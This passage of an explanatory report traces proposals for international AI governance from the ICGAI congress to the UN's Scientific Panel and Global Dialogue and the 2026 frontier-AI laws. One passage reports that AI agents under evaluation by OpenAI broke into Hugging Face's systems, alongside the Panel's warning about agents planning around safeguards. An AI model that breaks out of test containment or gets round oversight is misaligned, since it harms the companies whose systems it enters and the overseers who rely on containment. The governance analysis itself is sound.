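Michael Møller, a former UN under-secretary-general, and Nanjira Sambuli, a Kenyan policy analyst, chaired both sessions. Wallach opened the first by describing problems he thought other initiatives were neglecting: nothing helped the many governance efforts to cooperate, and the public was losing confidence in governments and international institutions. He also complained of "patronizing inclusivity", in which powerful people decide who speaks for everyone else.

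The speakers agreed that more cooperation was needed but disagreed about its form. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, who was running the UN technology envoy's office, thought many of the important discussions had to take place at the UN. Doris Leuthard, a former president of Switzerland, wanted a new global framework for digital technology, comparable to the Bretton Woods agreements on international finance. She had served on a UN panel that decided against proposing a new organisation because creating one takes so much time and money. Danit Gal, a Cambridge researcher who had advised the UN, argued for many coexisting initiatives and warned against letting Western principles become everyone's standards by default.

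Xue Lan, who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance, came closest to Wallach and Marchant's diagnosis. He described many organisations with overlapping roles and no clear leader, and wanted inclusive global platforms to coordinate them. He also objected to small groups of countries setting rules that exclude others. His support was valuable to the organisers, who had worried about China's absence from international discussions. But several of these talks were recordings, and the speakers could not negotiate with each other.

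#### 13 April: who should take part

Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021) is the transcript of the second session. On the first of its two panels, the former Bosnian prime minister Zlatko Lagumdzija called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the UN's nuclear agency. He wanted governments firmly involved, and recalled that the nuclear agency took from 1946 to 1957 to set up. Cordel Green, head of Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission, proposed a loose movement of existing groups because he thought people trusted relationships more than institutions. Eileen Donahoe, who directs the Stanford incubator, argued that human rights law already covers most of the dangers and that governance could start there.

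The second panel discussed children, women and minorities, consumers, people with disabilities, and workers. Beeban Kidron, a British campaigner for children's rights, described how she had used existing law to extend data protection to everyone under 18, at a time when many online services treated 13-year-olds as adults. Christina Colclough, who works on labour and technology, said companies should have to involve workers in governing the systems that schedule or hire them.

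In March, Wallach had said he hoped to end this session by asking whether the UN's plans could be made to work or whether the world needed a new body. That question was the closest the online programme came to the original purpose of the Congress, but the session ran late, and Wallach instead used the last few minutes to ask Amandeep Singh Gill a general question about the way forward. Gill, a former Indian ambassador who had helped run the UN panel, advised people not to expect a UN treaty on AI and said that no single entity could rule the digital world. He preferred a layered approach that would connect local and global governance.

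Neither transcript records a vote, a joint declaration or the adoption of any text. The speakers did not draft guidelines for opaque algorithms, and they did not decide to found a GGCC or anything else.

### The Global Governance Network for AI

The main proposal from the preparations was for a Global Governance Network for AI (GGN-AI). It came from the Stanford workshop, where Donahoe hosted 20 to 25 people from governments, Microsoft, Google and universities. Wallach credited it to the group rather than to individual authors.

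He described the basic idea in his May 2020 webinar as "multi-stakeholder, multilevel trust networks." The Stanford group assumed that many separate bodies would continue to govern AI and wanted something to help them cooperate. The network would include governments, large technology companies, and people who are affected by AI but have little say over it. Wallach told the March session that others had recommended networks whose members would elect their own representatives. Each representative would need the trust of their own group and of the other representatives. The network could be part of the UN, another existing body or a new one.

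The framework's tasks are much the same as those of a GGCC. On a page titled *World Technology Network's International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)*, the co-convener says the framework must serve as an honest broker, monitor developments and raise concerns. ICGAI did not expect a new mechanism to have enforcement powers, at least initially, but hoped it could provide "light coordination".

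The main difference is that the network would rely more on representation for its authority, while a GGCC would have to earn its influence. This partly answers the circular problem of credibility and influence, because elected representatives could claim to speak for those who elected them before the network had achieved anything.

But fair elections among such groups would be very hard to organise. At the second session, Patrick Lafayette, who spoke about disability, said he could represent blind and visually impaired people in the Caribbean only "to some degree", and that he did not speak for people there with every kind of disability. A global network would have to find someone whom disabled people everywhere accepted, and then do the same for workers, consumers and children. Wallach did not explain at either session who would decide which groups received seats, how they would vote or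 who would pay. The organisers had also chosen all the speakers themselves, which is hard to avoid at a conference but is close to the practice Wallach had criticised.

The UN was meanwhile planning an advisory body on AI that would bring together governments, companies and civil society. Spatolisano said it would deal with inclusion, coordination and capacity building, and would share best practices. Wallach told the March session that this "looks very similar to what we were putting forward." He also said the ideas behind the network had fed into the UN panel's recommendations and other initiatives. They may have, since many of the same people took part in both efforts. But the panel published its report in June 2019, before the Stanford workshop, so the finished proposal cannot have influenced it. Similar ideas were also common by then, as Wallach acknowledged when he said his project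 had built on other people's proposals.

ICGAI supported the UN's plan and contributed to consultations on it. Wallach was unsure whether the UN would set up the proposed body or make it effective. In April he noted that few governments had endorsed the secretary-general's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which contained the proposal. He thought a new organisation might still be needed if the body failed.

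### Why the Congress founded nothing

The pandemic is the obvious reason the 450-person meeting in Prague did not happen, and it also made the substitute much weaker. Wallach regretted that participants were giving presentations and "not sitting together", which mattered because the project was meant to get rival organisations to cooperate.

However, the Congress was already late when the pandemic began, as the New York participants had wanted it to meet in November 2019. The organisers do not say why they missed that date. One likely reason is that they had few resources. Clark called the project a "virtually all-volunteer" effort, and a graduate student, Volha Litvinets, helped with logistics. Wallach thanked Clark for encouraging him to continue at the many points when the initiative might have faltered. Preparing an international congress in a little over a year would be difficult even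 for a well-funded organisation.

The lack of a government mandate probably mattered more to what happened after the cancellation. The Global Partnership on AI began as a French and Canadian initiative within the G7. Raja Chatila, who co-chaired one of its working groups, told the March session that it had launched in June 2020 with 15 countries and gained four more by the end of the year. It had a secretariat at the OECD and expert centres in Montreal and Paris. Governments had already committed themselves to the partnership, and they started it despite the pandemic. ICGAI had a supportive city and many distinguished advisers, but no members who were obliged to continue.

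Even governments that joined such a body did not necessarily want it to do much. Colclough, who sat on the partnership's board, said there was resistance to committing to any joint regulation. A successful meeting in Prague might therefore have produced a declaration and a committee without persuading governments to change their behaviour.

Competing initiatives also took away part of the Congress's purpose. Wallach recalled in the Carnegie Council webinar that very little was happening internationally when he and his colleagues began. Then the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum all became involved. Government leaders and, to some extent, companies organised without the Congress, so its organisers put more emphasis on bringing in everyone else. The Global Solutions Initiative, which develops policy ideas for the G20, published a competing proposal that drew on Wallach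 and Marchant's work, citing their 2019 article on the urgent need for coordination. It recommends a coordinating committee under the G20, preceded by an informal forum, and argues that the G20 is the right institution because of its influence on international policy. This resembles the plan for a congress followed by a GGCC, but with governments in charge from the start.

By Wallach and Marchant's argument, the need for a coordinator grew as the field became more crowded. But each new organisation could also offer to coordinate, and those backed by governments had an advantage. The online sessions suggest that existing bodies were willing to send speakers to a forum, but do not show that any of them would have let its organisers coordinate their work.

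The organisers later described their aims more modestly. The Hastings report said the Congress "will initiate the creation of a new international mechanism" to monitor AI and find gaps in its oversight. The ICGAI website later stated that there was "never any illusion" that the Congress would itself be the vehicle for governing AI. The two statements are compatible, but the website disclaims an aim that the original plan did not include. The organisers had hoped to start a lasting body through the Congress but did not manage to.

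The Congress also did not start coordinated monitoring of AI, which Wallach and Marchant had considered more important than founding a particular organisation. At the end of the April session, Wallach said the organisers might still meet in Prague or another city after the pandemic, and that he and Kaspersen would continue to develop governance proposals through their AI and Equality Initiative at the Carnegie Council. ICGAI's *Events* lists no later meeting.

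## What happened to the idea, 2021 to 2026

After the Congress, Wallach and Kaspersen continued their work through the AI and Equality Initiative. In June 2023 the initiative and the IEEE's standards arm held expert workshops at UNESCO in Paris and at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in Geneva. Several people who had worked on ICGAI took part, including Møller, Sambuli, Chatila and Karachalios. The workshops led to a new framework for governing AI, which the organisers presented to UN officials in July. In September they sent it to Amandeep Singh Gill, by then the UN technology envoy, who had spoken at the second online session of the Congress.

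### The 2023 framework and the Global AI Observatory

In Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), Kaspersen, Wallach and their collaborators list five components:

- A neutral technical organisation would work out which laws, standards and best practices have won the widest acceptance around the world.
- A Global AI Observatory (GAIO) would report on AI systems and their effects, as close to real time as possible.
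- A "normative governance capability" with limited enforcement powers would promote compliance with global standards.
- A toolbox for assessment and certification would let people outside the developing company check whether a system meets a standard.
- Technical tools, free to everyone, would help auditors and regulators to inspect AI systems.

In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue that only the normative governance capability requires a treaty. They consider GAIO the most important of the others. It would benefit from a treaty, or at least a formal resolution, but could start without either.

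A separate group, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), wrote the detailed plan for GAIO in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. They modelled GAIO on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments scientific findings and leaves policy to them, but GAIO would have to work much faster. It would keep a database of incidents, such as someone using AI to create a dangerous pathogen, and a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. It would also collect data on investment and use, run working groups on subjects such as jobs and healthcare, draft model laws for governments to adapt, and publish an annual report.

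Wallach and his co-authors present the plan as a continuation of the earlier ones, listing the GCC, the GGCC and the network proposed for Prague as previous names for something similar. As before, existing institutions would keep doing much of the work, and a new body would help them cooperate and take on neglected tasks. Insurers' conditions and journals' publication rules still count as soft law.

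But GAIO would mainly monitor AI systems, whereas a GCC would have monitored efforts to govern them. For hiring software, a GCC would have known about every code of conduct, while GAIO would know which software was in wide use, what tests it had passed and what harm it had done. That is probably more useful to a regulator, but much harder to find out, because codes are usually public and companies keep test results to themselves. Mulgan and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers and setting rules for access to models, but a body without legal powers could not make a company obey those rules.

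In 2013 Marchant and Wallach hoped to avoid regulation, but ten years later Wallach and colleagues wrote that a treaty would be preferable and that "we are forced to rely on soft law" until governments agree on one. They also reduced industry's role. Companies were to sit on a GCC's steering committee, but the 2023 framework gave them no final say over norms or enforcement.

The framework has no national committees. Instead of scoring programmes, the neutral technical organisation would only assess how widely people accept a standard, not whether it works, so a code could do well because it is too vague for anyone to object to.

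Wallach and his co-authors concede that GAIO's structure still has to be worked out, and Mulgan's group does not discuss who would pay for it. Nobody appears to have founded GAIO. Wallach stopped co-leading the Carnegie Council initiative in 2024, according to UN Library & Archives Geneva's *A Dangerous Master Revisited*. By then the UN was planning a scientific body of its own.

### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

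In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed the 39-member High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an advisory body he had proposed in his 2020 roadmap. Its rapporteurs wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that existing efforts were too fragmented and that 118 countries were not party to any AI governance framework. According to heise online's *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform*, co-chair Carme Artigas said the aim was to align the practices of existing institutions, not to replace them. Marchant and Wallach had described the aim of a GCC in much the same way.

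The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments agreed to both in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set the terms the following August in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

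The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel writes an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add briefs on particular topics. It has no power to demand information from companies.

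The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. They discuss cooperation and share best practices, and the two co-chairs write a summary. The resolution that created the Dialogue does not provide for binding decisions.

The UN supports both bodies from existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Disclosure alone would not have satisfied ICON's critics, who already knew it took industry money. The resolution also excludes military AI, so neither body can take up autonomous weapons, which were Wallach and Marchant's main case for a global committee.

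In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as the UN recorded. The American speaker said that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. The Panel has very little authority, but American opposition still matters because many of the leading AI companies are American.

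#### What they have produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. On the page introducing the report, the Panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. According to the Panel's figures, reported in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months.

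In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief about an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doubts that today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand and plan around them. The brief came out within months of the incident, which is fast for the UN and close to the early warning that Wallach and Marchant had wanted.

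The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports over 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 from 163 countries. By either count, it was many times larger than the meeting planned for Prague.

The Dialogue's results were modest. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four general points on which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found agreement. These were that AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications, that countries have very unequal access to it, that its development must respect human rights and protect children, and that no single government, company or institution can govern it alone. The agreement on human rights is weaker than it looks, because legal scholars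 writing for EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The scholars thought universal access to the technology was the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a more demanding task. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

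### Who does a GCC's work now

Other organisations have taken on much of the work Wallach and Marchant wanted a GCC to do. The table gives the closest match for each of the seven functions.

| Function | Who performs it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | The OECD's AI Policy Observatory, for national policies and trends | Many countries and most private programmes |
| Gap and overlap analysis | The UN Advisory Body in 2024; the Dialogue's co-chairs in general terms | Regular, detailed comparison of programmes |
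| Early warning | The UN Panel | Access to company data; military AI |
| Scoring | No one | Ratings of whether programmes meet their own goals |
| Stakeholder forum | The UN Dialogue | Time, and joint recommendations |
| Trusted public source | The UN Panel | Support from the United States |
| Convener of negotiations | No one | A broker who brings the parties together over one neglected problem |

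No international body appears to have taken on scoring or brokering. These are the two functions most likely to antagonise people, because those who receive low scores resent them, and companies and governments have to make concessions in a negotiation. The talks before the second Dialogue come closest to brokering, but they are among governments and concern priorities rather than the terms of a particular programme.

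Dividing the work also has a drawback. The Panel could explain what went wrong at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but it is not allowed to recommend a remedy. The Dialogue can spend an afternoon discussing the case in 2027. Neither has the job of bringing together AI companies, their insurers and their customers to agree on how to contain agents during tests, which is roughly what a GCC would have done next.

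The Dialogue's value as a forum is also in doubt. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, co-hosted an event in Geneva that July. Participants thought international AI forums had created places to talk, but had not been open about how anyone's contribution affected the outcome.

### Resemblance and influence

Wallach told the Congress in 2021 that the ideas behind his network had contributed to the UN's work. Those ideas had opportunities to reach the UN. His group presented its 2023 framework to UN officials a few months before Guterres formed the Advisory Body. ICGAI lists Gill and Bengio among its advisers, along with four people who later sat on the Advisory Body: Virginia Dignum, Arisa Ema, Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng.

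The documents suggest that the Panel and the Dialogue came from earlier UN work rather than from the GCC proposal. Leila Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel the "direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* traces both the Panel and the Dialogue through the Advisory Body to the 2020 roadmap. The General Assembly's resolution cites only earlier Assembly resolutions. The works that cite the GCC are proposals and academic papers, such as the plan for a G20 committee and Wallach's later articles.

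The UN also influenced the Congress. According to the Carnegie Council transcript, Møller told the second session that the first had received input from the Secretary-General's roadmap. Both groups could also have copied the IPCC independently. Wallach's claim may be true, but the evidence for it is his own account and a list of shared acquaintances. The link from the GCC to GAIO is better documented because Wallach and his co-authors state it themselves, although Mulgan's group, which wrote the detailed plan, names the IPCC as its model.

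### The laws that arrived

Legislatures have since passed several laws that test Wallach and Marchant's dilemma of no regulation or bad regulation.

Three American states have passed laws to regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A safety framework explains which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. It covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time.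 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

The European Union went further by passing a comprehensive law, the AI Act of 2024, but then delayed some of its most important parts. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

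Much of this supports Wallach and Marchant. The European delay shows hard law failing to keep up. In the United States, leading developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before any state required them, so soft law preceded legislation, as Wallach and Marchant had expected. The states also disagree about details such as how quickly to report an incident, the kind of inconsistency a GCC was supposed to notice. The laws are also slow compared with the technology. If the Panel's doubling time holds, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle will grow more than fivefold between the signing of the Illinois law in July 2026 and the start of its audits.

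However, the state laws also weaken the dilemma. They require a company to write and publish a safety framework and report what goes wrong, but they leave much of the technical content to the company. It can revise the framework when the technology changes, without waiting for a new statute. The frameworks may be weak, but the laws are less likely to become obsolete than a list of technical requirements. Wallach and Marchant treated adaptability mainly as an advantage of soft law and gave little thought to such statutes.

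Legislatures can sometimes move quickly, too. The amendment that postponed Europe's high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment came into force. Marchant's 2019 prediction that comprehensive regulation was unlikely has proved wrong for Europe but more accurate for the United States, where the states acted and Congress did not pass a comparable law.

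The Panel's findings pose a problem for both kinds of law. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that AI is outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". A standards body can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a statute, but both lack the scientific understanding they need to decide what to write.

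### Is a single coordinator still wanted?

Many experts now expect a network of overlapping institutions, and some prefer this arrangement. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI governance researchers convened specialists to discuss how the world could reach scientific agreement on AI's risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that the specialists thought no single institution or process could lead the effort, because the requirements conflict. For example, political support depends on including many countries, which tends to slow the science down. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! likewise see the Dialogue as a place to compare the approaches of the G7, the OECD and others and, where appropriate, make them compatible.

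Some writers want a stronger central coordinator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* warns that, without a credible one, governments will compete to spread their own rules and lock in an economic advantage. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a global roadmap with the UN at its centre, so that each annual meeting builds on the last. This would give the Dialogue some of the continuity that a permanent GCC staff would have provided.

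Before the General Assembly settled the Panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed giving governments a larger role through a council of 40 states. The council would approve the annual report, by a two-thirds majority if necessary, and could change its wording by the same majority. States that disagreed could add footnotes. Governments might take a report more seriously after voting for it, but they could also remove findings they disliked. The General Assembly left this council out, so the Panel can publish its conclusions without government approval, and governments are free to ignore them.

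The disagreement is narrower than it was in 2020, when Cihon and colleagues compared a central agency with scattered institutions. Hardly anyone in the current debate objects to coordination itself, though the US government objects to the UN doing it. The harder problem is how much a coordinator can achieve if everyone must agree. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that the Dialogue's legitimacy comes from including every country, which also makes it difficult to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept. A GGCC would have faced the same difficulty with less official standing.

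Governments will review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027 and may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. By that time the Dialogue will have met twice, for about four days in all.
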